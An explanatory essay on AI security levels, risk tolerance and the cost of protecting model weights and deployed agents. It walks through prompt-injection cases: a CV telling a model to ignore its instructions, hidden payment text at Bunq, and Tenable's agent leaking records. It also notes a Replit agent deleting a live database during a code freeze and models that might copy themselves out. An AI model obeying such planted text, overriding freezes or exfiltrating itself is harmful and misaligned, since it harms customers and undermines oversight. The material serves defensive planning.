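# The cost of higher security levels for AI systems, and setting the risk tolerance for a deployment

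## What security levels, residual risk and risk tolerance mean

Organisations that build AI systems or offer them to customers have to decide how much protection to pay for and how much remaining danger to accept. A security level is a grade of protection defined by the kind of attacker it should stop, whatever mix of locks, software and staff that takes. RAND, an American research institute, defines five such levels for AI models, each matched to a class of attacker. Residual risk is the danger that remains once the protection is working, and risk tolerance is the limit an organisation sets on that danger.

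Frontier developers and deployers approach these questions with different risks in mind. A frontier developer trains the most capable models and worries that a foreign state might try to copy its model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A deployer puts an AI product into use, often on a model that someone else trained, and worries more about fraud, leaked customer data and embarrassing mistakes.

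### A customer-service agent that can issue refunds

Suppose an online retailer puts an AI agent on its help page. The retailer rents a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment (or "token") from the text so far. The retailer's software sends the model each customer's message along with the company's instructions, then carries out whatever action the model's output calls for. The agent has one tool that looks up customer records (names, addresses, orders and earlier complaints) and another that refunds money to a customer's card.

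The assets are the records, the refund money, the paid access to the model and the customers' trust. The likely attackers range from shoppers who falsely report missing parcels to gangs that want to sell the records or drain the refund account. The attack surface is all the points at which someone could try to get in or get data out, including the chat window and every order note, e-mail and attachment that the agent reads. Safeguards might include requiring customers to sign in, capping the refunds the agent can issue by itself, sending larger ones to a human, logging everything and keeping a switch that turns the agent off.

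A similar real system failed publicly in 2026. Meta's AI support assistant for Instagram helped people regain access to locked accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) described the method that attackers shared on Telegram. They used a VPN to appear near the victim's home town, asked for a password reset, chose to chat with the assistant and told it to link the account to a new e-mail address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, and they used it to reset the password. Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people affected. This is probably an upper figure, because the rightful owners may have made some of the logins counted, according to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*. The campaign ran for nearly seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected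 over to 20000 accounts*. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026) dates the company's discovery to 31 May, the same day the instructions began to spread on Telegram, which suggests that its monitoring was weak.

*Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026) quotes Meta's lawyer as saying that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that a bug was to blame. She has an obvious interest in blaming a bug rather than a gullible chatbot, but her explanation fits The Decoder's account, in which the recovery tool sent reset links to unverified addresses. An ordinary check in the software around the model would probably have stopped the attack, however persuasive the attacker. So would a second login factor, since the hackers admitted that their method failed against accounts that had one.

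### Four kinds of failure

Model theft means that someone copies the weights. The thief can then run the model without its owner's restrictions, and the owner has no practical way to get the copy back. This risk is mostly the developer's concern, because the weights are on the developer's machines, but it also becomes the retailer's concern if the retailer hosts its own copy.

Misuse through normal access happens when someone gets a system to do something its owner never intended without breaking in, using only the access every user has. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that between late 2025 and early 2026, users of Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus got past its shopping instructions and used the costly general-purpose model underneath for free. In one test, Rufus refused to help find a basic item of clothing and then listed places to obtain dangerous chemicals.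 The article also casts doubt on other reports of such misuse. Viral posts claimed that customers had used the McDonald's and Chipotle bots to write code, but a source familiar with the McDonald's inquiry told the magazine that the inquiry had found no sign of this, and Chipotle said its bot did not use generative AI.

Developers can face misuse far more serious than a stolen subscription. The US policy group ARI recounts in *Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* that Anthropic put extra safeguards around its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because the model might help people with basic technical knowledge make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

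Prompt injection is manipulation of a model through text that it reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its instructions and approve the application, and the model may do so. Older software had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a database command. Programmers fixed it by making the database always treat such text as data. Language models have no equivalent fix, because they receive instructions and data as a single run of text and predict what comes next.

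The attack is usually called direct prompt injection when the attacker types the text into the chat. It is called indirect when the attacker plants the text somewhere the system will later read, as with the CV, and the victim may then be the person using the system. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test of indirect injection at the digital bank Bunq. They sent €0.02 to a customer account and hid instructions in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could be made to deliver a convincing phishing message. Vissers and Van hamme work for a firm that sells protection against such attacks, and the bank was involved in the demonstration, so it is evidence that such an attack is possible, not that criminals have used it.

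Written rules do not close that route. Researchers at the security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent on Microsoft's Copilot Studio, loaded it with dummy customer records and, as SecurityBrief UK reports, instructed it to verify each customer's identity before sharing anything. Prompt injection bypassed that instruction. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* reports that the agent could disclose several customers' records, including card details, and book a free holiday. The retailer's refund agent would be vulnerable to the same attack if its identity check were only a written instruction.

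Direct injection and misuse overlap, and Fast Company calls what happened to Rufus "prompt injection". A shopper who types an override to get an undeserved refund is doing both, because misuse refers to the user's goal and prompt injection to how the text affects the model.

A model can make errors or take unauthorised actions without an attacker. The refund agent might pay twice for one parcel, refund the wrong order or promise terms that the company does not offer. Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* lists an incident in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. The top 10 itself comes from OWASP (2025), a software-security foundation, and one entry covers agents that misuse legitimate tools. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes this misuse to ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges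 or poisoned inputs, so the entry includes both accidents and attacks. Grouping them is sensible because a cap on refunds limits the loss whether a fraudster or a misread order number caused the payment.

### What the deployer controls and what the developer controls

| Failure | In the developer's hands | In the deployer's hands |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Guarding the weights and limiting which staff can reach them | Choice of supplier; guarding any copy it hosts |
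| Misuse through normal access | Training the model to refuse; screening requests across all its customers | Sign-in, limits on volume and subject, closing abusive accounts |
| Prompt injection | Training the model to favour instructions over text found in data | Which text the agent reads, and which tools it can reach while reading it |
| Errors and unauthorised actions | Lowering the model's error rate | Refund caps, human approval, actions that staff can reverse |

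Only the developer can retrain a rented model or secure its weights. The deployer decides what the model connects to, which probably matters more for prompt injection. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. He also passes on a rule of thumb, from an exchange between two programmers, that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. For the refund agent, this means that a session with one customer can open only that customer's record, and that the retailer's software, not the model, enforces this limit. A successful injection through the chat window would then expose only what the customer could already see.

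NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the US standards agency's AI guidance, points out that developers often do not know how others will use their systems, while deployers may not notice that their use carries risks the developer never considered. A model that is adequate for drafting e-mails carries different risks once somebody gives it a refund tool.

### Risk and its parts

NIST defines risk as a combination of the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), another NIST publication, expresses this as a formula in which exposure equals the total loss if the event happens multiplied by the probability that it will. Calculated over a year, this is the expected annual loss.

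The formula needs a specific event. "I'm worried about floods" is their example of an entry that nobody can analyse. A usable entry names a cause, a weakness, the thing harmed and the result. For the retailer, "AI fraud" is too vague, but one can at least try to attach numbers to "A fraudster hides instructions in a return form, the agent reads them, and the company pays for goods that never came back." The numbers in the table below are invented for illustration.

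| Term | Meaning | Example for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | A possible harmful event, weighed by its probability and its size | Hidden instructions in return forms lead to false refunds |
| Likelihood | The probability of the event over a stated period | 10% in a year |
| Impact | The loss if it happens | $50,000 |
| Residual risk | What remains after the safeguards are in place | With a refund cap, still 10% a year, but a loss of $5,000 |
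| Risk appetite | The broad amount and kind of risk the organisation will take in pursuit of its aims | "We accept small payment errors in return for faster service, but we do not gamble with customer data" |
| Risk tolerance | The specific limit on residual risk for one system or objective | An expected loss from false refunds of no more than $1,000 a year |

Before the cap, the expected annual loss is 10% of $50,000, or $5,000, which is five times the tolerance. With the cap, it is $500, which is within the tolerance. Quinn and colleagues also distinguish target residual risk, the amount an organisation would prefer to carry, from actual residual risk, the amount it carries once its safeguards are running. The safeguards may work less well than their designers hoped, so someone has to check that the actual risk does not exceed the target.

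People often use risk appetite and risk tolerance interchangeably, but an example from ISACA, a professional association for IT governance, shows the difference. For a travel company's chatbot, the appetite statement accepts "a moderate level of risk" where the technology clearly improves service. The tolerance statement sets an error rate below 1% for bookings and inquiries, and downtime of no more than 0.5% of operating hours. Staff can measure the chatbot against these limits, but they could disagree about what counts as "moderate". The example later asks for fewer than 0.5% incorrect responses, which looks like much the same quantity as the error rate with a different limit, so a tolerance statement also needs to define what it counts.

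### Four responses to a risk

An organisation that has identified a risk can avoid it, reduce it, transfer it or accept it. The retailer would avoid the risk of false refunds by leaving out the refund tool and letting the agent only answer questions. Quinn and colleagues recommend avoidance where no cost-effective reduction exists, and say the calculation should include the lost opportunity. The retailer would reduce the risk by keeping the tool and adding the cap, the human approval and the logs. Reducing one risk can create other problems. For example, a stricter login keeps out some genuine customers as well as impostors.

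Transfer moves part of the loss to someone else, typically an insurer. It works for financial losses but does little to protect reputation, because customers whose addresses have leaked will blame the company that held their data.

Acceptance means carrying a risk that falls within tolerance, while continuing to monitor it and perhaps setting money aside. NIST's glossary includes a definition of risk response as an "intentional and informed decision", and the phrase matters most for acceptance. A retailer that never thought about hidden text in return forms carries that risk without having accepted it.

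Most deployments combine the four. The retailer might give the agent no access to stored card numbers, cap refunds, insure against a data breach and accept the occasional double payment.

### Why zero risk is not an available setting

Part of the reason is technical. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully cure prompt injection, and he concludes that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Stacking safeguards greatly reduces that risk but does not eliminate it. ARI calculates that if five layers each independently block 90% of attacks, 0.001% still get through, or ten in every million. Independence is a generous assumption, because a phrasing that gets past one filter may well get past the next if both learned from similar examples. Researchers have already published an attack aimed at layered defences.

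Removing the agent does not bring the risk to zero either, because the refunds go back to human staff, whom fraudsters also deceive. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security, made this comparison after the Instagram attacks. A shop can eliminate refund fraud only by not paying refunds at all.

NIST warns that trying to eliminate risk entirely can be counterproductive, because it uses scarce resources without regard to which risks matter. In the invented example, the cap reduces the expected loss from $5,000 to $500 a year and costs very little. Having a person check every refund would remove most of the remaining $500, but would cost a salary. If the retailer tolerates an expected loss of $1,000 a year, the cap is enough. If it tolerates only $100, it also needs the reviewer or something equally effective, and the agent may no longer be worth running.

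So it makes sense for the retailer to set its risk limit and its budget together. Quinn and colleagues describe the aim as keeping risk within appetite or tolerance as cost-effectively as possible, and call the planning iterative. If the cheapest safeguards that meet the limit cost more than the agent earns, the retailer can narrow what the agent does, look for a cheaper safeguard, drop the project, or raise the limit. Raising the limit is legitimate when the loss falls on the retailer alone, but much harder to defend when it would fall on customers, because their records are at stake and they had no part in setting the limit.

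## Deciding which attackers the system must withstand

Foreign intelligence services have far more money, skill and patience than the shoppers and gangs that the retailer expects. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers into five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, which correspond to its security levels, SL1 to SL5. RAND designed the scale for the theft of a frontier model's weights. It leaves out misuse through normal access and most prompt injection, so a deployer can use the scale only by analogy and has to cover those failures separately.

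### Five classes of attacker

The table gives RAND's rough upper bounds for a single operation in each class.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Level that answers it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | SL1 |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | SL2 |
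| OC3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's access | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | SL4 |
| OC5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

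The budgets understate what states can do because they cover only the operation itself. RAND gives the example of an attack on the Chrome browser that might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A criminal gang would spend half its OC3 budget on it, but an intelligence agency that already owned such a tool could reuse it for very little. Some effective tools are cheap for everyone. *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk by Lahav and Nevo, two of the RAND report's authors, describes a USB cable that takes over any computer it is plugged into and costs $180, so an OC1 attacker could buy five.

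Insiders belong to OC3 even though a disgruntled employee may have little money or hacking skill. Such an employee already has access, and RAND judged that stopping an insider takes about as much investment as stopping a professional gang.

### From attack methods to security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. From the interviews and published cases, it compiled 38 distinct methods, or attack vectors, that would bring a thief closer to the weights, and grouped them into nine categories. The methods range from cracking passwords and exploiting outdated software to bribing staff, tampering with suppliers' products and breaking in with weapons. RAND generally included a method only if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully. It made exceptions for some AI-specific attacks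 that most experts thought likely, and for a few state techniques that several experts vouched for without public proof.

The experts then estimated how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The score represents the likelihood that one operation would succeed against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. RAND placed the defence against each method in the lowest security level where the method scored above 1 for the corresponding class of attacker. For example, if a method scored 1 for OC1 to OC3, 3 for OC4 and 4 for OC5, the defence against it would first appear in SL4. RAND adjusted the lists over further rounds of consultation, partly to add overlapping protections in case one failed.

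The experts judged eight of the 38 methods likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Lahav and Nevo give examples of what only states can do. One is a military takeover of the building. Another depends on a Chinese law that requires anyone with a presence in China to report newly found software flaws to the government, which, they say, passes them to its own hackers. States also learned to read information from computers' electromagnetic emissions about four decades before a researcher published the technique in 1985. A company preparing for attacks by states should therefore expect some methods that nobody outside government knows about.

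The scores are informed guesses. Most experts commented on only a minority of the methods, and RAND condensed their views into a conceptual "center of mass" instead of a mathematical average. Each score describes a single operation, but attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had, for illustration, a 10% chance of success, ten independent attempts would have a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeated attempts matter for both the most and the least capable attackers. The top cyber nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, and a public chat window may attract that many crude attempts in a day.

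### What each level adds

SL1 is roughly what a company gets from a reputable cloud provider and sensible defaults. Staff use reasonably long passwords and a second login factor, the IT team normally installs updates within two weeks, and the whole security team may be one person. RAND considers this sufficient against only the most trivial attackers.

SL2 applies ordinary good practice to every part of the organisation. The weights stay on servers and off laptops, staff use hardware keys for sensitive work, an accredited outside firm tests the system, and someone qualified is on call at all hours. SL2 does not address insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at this level.

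SL3 addresses insiders and assumes that an outside attacker may also have obtained an employee's access, so it limits what any one employee can do. No more than 20 people can copy the weights, at least two must approve any change to sensitive code, and researchers normally work with the model through software that makes copying it difficult. SL3 also requires two independent security layers, each of which should protect the weights even if the other fails completely.

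One SL3 option lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits how much data can leave the server. This works because the weights are very large. RAND's example limit of 400 kilobytes an hour adds up to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need about 285 years to extract a one-terabyte model. A thief might settle for a compressed or partial copy, so RAND advises assuming that the useful part is at least ten times smaller. Extracting a tenth of the model would still take more than 28 years.

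At SL4, designers set critical limits in hardware instead of software, because an attacker who controls a server can switch off a software limit but cannot make a narrow cable carry more data. They limit all continuous output from the installation that holds the weights, for example to 5% of the weights' size per year. The installation is physically separate from other systems, and engineers remove or disable parts it does not need, such as Wi-Fi and spare USB ports. RAND asks for four independent security layers at this level because leading state groups may have many undisclosed software flaws to exploit.

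SL5 is meant to withstand the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. Outside production use, the weights sit on a network with no outside connection, nobody enters the area around them unsupervised, and there are eight independent layers of security. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for it.

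The levels are cumulative, and strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. An isolated server with eight layers of protection does little to protect the weights if someone has left a second copy on a test machine.

### How firm the upper levels are

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but their disagreements about SL4 and SL5 were fundamental. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. SL4 is a waste of money if the first group is right, and a developer that pays for SL5 is not getting the protection it wanted if the second group is right.

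They also disagreed about particular measures. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or infeasible. Supporters of output limits thought these would barely affect legitimate work, while critics expected severe harm for little benefit. Both could have a point, because the effect depends on how heavily the installation is used. For a one-terabyte model, a limit of 5% a year allows 50 gigabytes of output, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second, which is roughly 260 English words a second shared among all users. A small research team might never notice this limit, but a popular chatbot would exceed it almost immediately. RAND says that setting the threshold accurately needs more research.

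Secrecy makes these disputes hard to settle. Many of RAND's national security interviewees said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. An estimate based only on published attacks would be too low, but outsiders cannot check by how much. There is reasonably broad agreement about SL1 to SL3, but for SL4 and SL5 a developer has to decide how much weight to give to people who may have information they cannot share.

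### Different levels for different assets

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends the scale to the unpublished techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. The researchers consulted 20 experts and identified 44 attack methods. Six are new, including drawing secrets out of employees in conversation, looking over someone's shoulder and learning from former staff.

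Techniques need different protection because they can be small. A limit on output that would delay the theft of a terabyte for decades would not stop someone from explaining an idea in 30 seconds at a party. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing the work so that each person knows only the part they need. At the lower levels, staff informally share sensitive research only with the relevant teams. At the highest level, compartmentalisation can mean travel restrictions and living quarters on site, and nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

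A company can choose different security levels for different assets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a developer that protects its weights at level 4 and its techniques at level 2 because it thinks an adversary is more likely to go after the weights. Weights may be the more attractive target because they are immediately useful to anyone with the computers to run them, whereas a stolen training method also requires data, engineers and a lot of computing power. But a method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, so a rival state with its own AI industry might prefer to steal that. The scale does not include the opposite combination, strong protection for techniques and weak protection for weights, because each level for techniques includes the weight protections at the same level.

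Some experts from conventional cybersecurity doubted that soundproofed rooms and shielding against electromagnetic leaks were worth the cost, but most experts from intelligence backgrounds considered them essential for defending against states.

### Choosing a level for a frontier developer

RAND's scale shows what it would take to stop a given attacker, but an organisation has to decide for itself which attackers to stop. That decision depends on who would want the asset, what they could do with it and how much they could reasonably spend to get it.

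The weights of a leading model are valuable enough to attract state attackers. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An OC4 operation costs at most $10 million, so a state that could use such a model would spend far less stealing it than training one. The top cyber nations can each run more than 100 of these operations a year, so a developer could become a target without being near the top of a state's list. SL3 would not protect against these attackers, who have the most to gain. SL4 is therefore a reasonable goal for a developer's most capable weights, and SL5 becomes relevant if a state might make the model one of its few top priorities.

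The same developer can protect other models less. It has no reason to guard its own copies of a model once it has published the weights for anyone to download. But some unreleased models may need more protection than the public product. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay that appears to date from about May 2026, notes that developers keep some versions without safeguards for research and others that they have deliberately trained to misbehave. A thief would not have to remove restrictions from these models. The essay proposes protecting internal models against at least OC4 attackers if they are riskier than the developer's leading public model.

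A developer that chooses SL4 will need to build up to it. RAND advises organisations to make each level work properly before putting serious resources into the next, because the cost and effort rise steeply. The exception is anything that takes years to build, such as a separate data centre or specially designed hardware. A developer that expects to need either should start on it while still finishing the lower levels.

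### Choosing a level for the refund agent

The supplier guards the weights, so the retailer only has to choose a security level for its own systems. Most of its attackers will be opportunistic shoppers with OC1 resources at best. Professional fraudsters fall into OC2, and a gang that wants the whole customer database may reach OC3. A dishonest employee who can raise the refund cap also belongs in OC3. An intelligence agency is unlikely to spend a year attacking a shop's returns system. An airline or a phone company might decide differently, because spies care where people travel and whom they call.

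SL2 would be a sensible level for the retailer's systems overall, with a few SL3 measures where an insider or a gang could do the most damage. Two people should have to approve any change to the refund cap, and very few should be able to export the customer database. The retailer could also adapt the limit on output by capping how many records the agent can look up. As an invented example, if the retailer has 200,000 customers and its software allows the agent 150 lookups an hour, someone who took control of the agent would need about eight weeks to copy every record.

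That delay is only useful if somebody is watching, and Meta took nearly seven weeks to notice the attacks on its Instagram assistant.

Those attacks also show the main weakness of borrowing RAND's scale. An OC1 attacker could have used the same method, yet fast updates and a well-guarded data centre would not have stopped it, because the attackers used access the assistant already had. The retailer could meet every relevant SL2 measure and still lose money in the same way, so it also needs the safeguards around the agent itself.

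### Where frontier developers stand

No public audit assigns each frontier developer a security level, but outsiders have made estimates. In a talk on 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said that most frontier developers seemed to be just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She thought a few might have started on SL4 and that some were at a much lower level. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that companies do not publish the information. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier developers broadly at SL3.

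The essay also describes some progress beyond SL3. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, the company lets only approved programs run, which is an SL4 measure, and limits how much data can leave its network. The data limit falls short of SL4 because Anthropic applies it across the network rather than in hardware.

The essay's account of Anthropic's lapses in spring 2026 suggests that even an SL3 rating may be too high for parts of the company's security. In March, a badly configured publishing system revealed information about the unreleased Mythos Preview model, and the company accidentally exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. In April, an unauthorised group reached Mythos Preview through a contractor's access. The essay does not report that anyone copied the weights in these incidents. But SL2 is already meant to prevent configuration errors and excessive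 access, and a developer that neglects these problems can be vulnerable to an OC2 attacker even if it has several SL4 measures in place.

The two estimates are consistent with steady improvement over the year, but different people made them, without a common test. Both come from people arguing for stronger security. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants American developers to be able to reach SL5, and the essay calls for government support for SL4. Nobody in these sources claims that a developer has reached SL5. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes current best practice as short of that level, and Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that leading companies' public commitments do not amount to a plan for robust security.

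If frontier developers are at about SL3, they can probably stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence agency. Security for their most capable weights would then be one level below what the weights' value justifies.

### How AI makes attackers stronger

RAND defines its attacker classes by people, time, money and expertise. AI tools can replace some of each. If a model can search a program for flaws and write the code to exploit them, one capable person may be able to do in weeks what used to take a team of ten several months. That person can attempt some OC3 attacks on an OC2 budget. RAND's scores describe what was feasible in 2024, so a system that meets the SL3 list today may stop fewer attackers than it would have then.

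An early sign of this came in 2025, when Thiergart's talk mentioned that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 model to find a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs many of the world's servers. By 2026 the evidence was broader. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the UK government assessed that AI cyber capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months, compared with every eight months before. The essay adds that the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, corroborated the rapid progress in autonomous hacking with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

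Doubling every four months means an eightfold increase in a year, while doubling every eight months means slightly less than a threefold increase. These figures describe performance on test tasks. The cost of a real attack may not fall as fast, because an intruder also has to avoid detection and may need physical access or a cooperative employee. AI is also much better suited to some of RAND's 38 attack methods than to others. It can help find software flaws and write convincing phishing messages, but it cannot give a criminal gang legal cover or a tap on a telephone network. AI will probably bring many OC2 attackers close to OC3 capability sooner than it brings OC3 attackers close to the capability of states.

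Deadlines for software updates show how a fixed standard can become outdated. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. RAND's SL2 allows up to 21 days to install security updates on production systems, and SL3 allows seven days for critical ones. An organisation could follow either rule and remain exposed for days after attackers had a working method. To get the protection SL3 was meant to provide, it would now have to install updates much faster than SL3 requires.

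AI can strengthen defenders too. OpenAI offers vetted security specialists versions of its models with fewer restrictions on cyber work, so the specialists may find some flaws before attackers do. But Thiergart argues that developers should treat the models they run internally as a new type of insider, because a model with access to the company's systems might try to copy itself out of them or take control of resources. RAND's classes cover human attackers, and SL3's background checks were written for human employees.

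An organisation that needs two years to reach a security level should plan for the attackers it expects in two years. It should also favour defences that work even if the attacker is skilled. Faster hacking tools make a seven-day deadline for installing updates less effective, but they do not increase the capacity of a cable or raise a refund cap enforced by the retailer's software, provided the attacker cannot access the cable or the software.

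## Estimating what the next level will cost

There appears to be no public price for SL1, SL2, SL3 or SL4. For SL5 there is one very rough figure, from an essay by Nevo, who writes that full-scale facilities would need "tens of billions in funding". The essay does not break this sum down, so a reader cannot tell how much of it pays for security and how much for the chips and power that any large data centre needs. The first version of the SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, gives no price.

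RAND's warning that costs rise steeply from one security level to the next is plausible, but RAND does not give a rate, and the reasons for the rise affect some organisations much more than others. An organisation therefore has to build its own estimate from the measures it lacks, how long they would take to put in place and how much they would slow its work. Prices from older security schemes can serve as a rough check.

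### Why the next level tends to cost more

Because the levels are cumulative, a company that moves up to SL3 keeps paying for everything in SL2. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SL2 costs $2 million a year and the SL3 measures add $6 million. The move adds $6 million a year and brings the total security budget to $8 million, and whoever approves it needs to see both figures. The company may also have to replace some earlier purchases, such as a login system designed on the assumption that employees are honest, once it starts defending itself against insiders.

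RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) gives an idea of how much work one level involves. It sets out 262 controls, or individual requirements, adapted from a NIST catalogue to address 31 attack methods. RAND designed the controls so that a company could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. This timeline doesn't give a price, but it suggests that SL3 mostly requires organising known measures, with little need to invent new ones. A company that already follows the NIST catalogue would start well ahead.

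Security costs more when there are more attack methods, because the defender has to block every method that could work on its own. Suppose an attacker could try each of the 38 methods in RAND's 2024 report once, and each had an independent 2% chance of success. The chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.98³⁸, or about 54%. If the defender blocked half the methods perfectly and ignored the rest, the chance would still be 32%. To get it down to 10% by improving every defence equally, the defender would have to cut each method's chance of success from 2% to about 0.28%. Real methods are not independent and few attackers would try them all, but the example shows why a company cannot reach a security level by spending heavily on only its ten favourite defences.

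Lower levels consist largely of things a company can buy, such as hardware keys and monitoring programs, whose makers spread the development costs over thousands of customers. Very few organisations need to withstand the most capable states, so each of them pays a much larger share of the engineering costs and sometimes has to fund research that may fail. Tools that a company writes for itself are also more expensive to check for flaws. Some of a popular program's many outside users report the flaws they find, but a tool with 50 users inside one company gets that scrutiny only if the company pays for it.

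At the upper levels, spending more does not always get the work done faster. A developer has to plan buildings and special hardware years ahead, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add vetting programmes and supplier checks to that list. Thiergart and colleagues limited the first version of their standard to items that need this much lead time. Their task force aims to let American developers switch on SL5 within three to six months of choosing to do so, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A developer following this plan would pay early for the buildings and chips that take years, and pay for the rest only if it decided to go ahead. If it never needed SL5, the early spending would have bought only the option to switch it on quickly.

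State attackers can spread their costs more easily than defenders can. The attack on the Chrome browser that RAND priced at $500,000 would cost an intelligence agency $5,000 per operation if the agency used it 100 times, but each of the 100 targets has to protect its own buildings and vet its own staff. The agency's advantage ends if one target notices the attack and the browser's maker fixes the flaw, so good detection at one company protects many others. But that company pays the whole cost of the detection and receives only part of the benefit. Nevo similarly points out that most of the harm from a compromised AI system falls on people outside the company. For both reasons, companies spend less on security than would be best for society.

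### What an extra layer buys

An extra layer of security can cost as much as the previous one but stop far fewer attacks. In its calculation for stacked safeguards, ARI assumed that each layer lets 10% of attacks through and that the layers fail independently.

Now suppose that 2% of attacks defeat every layer at once, perhaps because the attacker has the password of an administrator who can switch them all off. The other 98% of attacks still have to get past the layers one by one. The share that gets through *n* layers is

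0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1ⁿ

| Layers | Share that gets through if all failures are independent | Share that gets through if 2% defeat every layer |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 11.8% |
| Two | 1% | 2.98% |
| Three | 0.1% | 2.10% |

The third layer cuts successful attacks by nine-tenths if the layers fail independently, but by less than a third if they have the shared weakness. In that case, adding more layers can't bring the attack success rate below 2%.

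If each layer costs $1 million and the company faces 1,000 attacks, then with the shared weakness the first layer stops 882 attacks, at about $1,100 each. The second stops another 88, at about $11,000 each, and the third stops about nine more, at over $110,000 each. The third layer may still be worth buying if a single successful attack means losing the weights of a frontier model. But the company should first check whether it can reduce the shared weakness. If it could halve that weakness from 2% to 1%, two layers would let through 1.99% of attacks, slightly less than three layers let through with the weakness at 2%.

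For the refund agent, fixing the shared weakness might mean preventing the person who can raise the refund cap from also turning off the log. This would probably cost much less than adding another filter.

Thiergart and colleagues apply the same reasoning to traffic between SL5 buildings. They require at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product is unlikely to compromise both. The second manufacturer adds a contract to manage and a product to test and maintain. Independent layers therefore tend to cost more than two copies of the same layer, but a second copy might add almost no protection against an attacker who knows a flaw in the first.

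### What SL5 would involve

Thiergart and colleagues assume a developer close to automating its AI research. At that stage, they argue, a frontier model's value comes increasingly from the research it does inside the company rather than from customers. This affects the price because the SL5 network has no outside connections and cannot serve the public. To sell access to the same model, the developer would have to run another copy on a less protected network, where it would be easier to steal. Keeping a model at SL5 may therefore mean giving up its sales, which could cost more than the building.

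Within this network, the weights sit in smaller isolated zones called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave has to fit inside one building, and hardware limits how much data can leave it. Anything over the limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This would be a serious obstacle for a developer that trains one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange updates over a network throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, carried on physical media, but they accept that such training may prove infeasible.

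The buildings follow the US intelligence community's rules for SCIFs, the secure rooms in which its staff handle their most sensitive material. Walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed shell, normally without windows, and wireless devices are forbidden. Special equipment on the power supply prevents outsiders from learning about the computers' activity from the power line. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material. Racks in the enclaves must weaken electromagnetic emissions by 100 decibels, a ten-billionfold reduction in power. The standard goes further than the normal SCIF rules in one respect, because an SL5 developer would need hardened, alarmed conduit around cables that carry encrypted traffic from the enclaves, whereas the SCIF rules require it only for unencrypted traffic.

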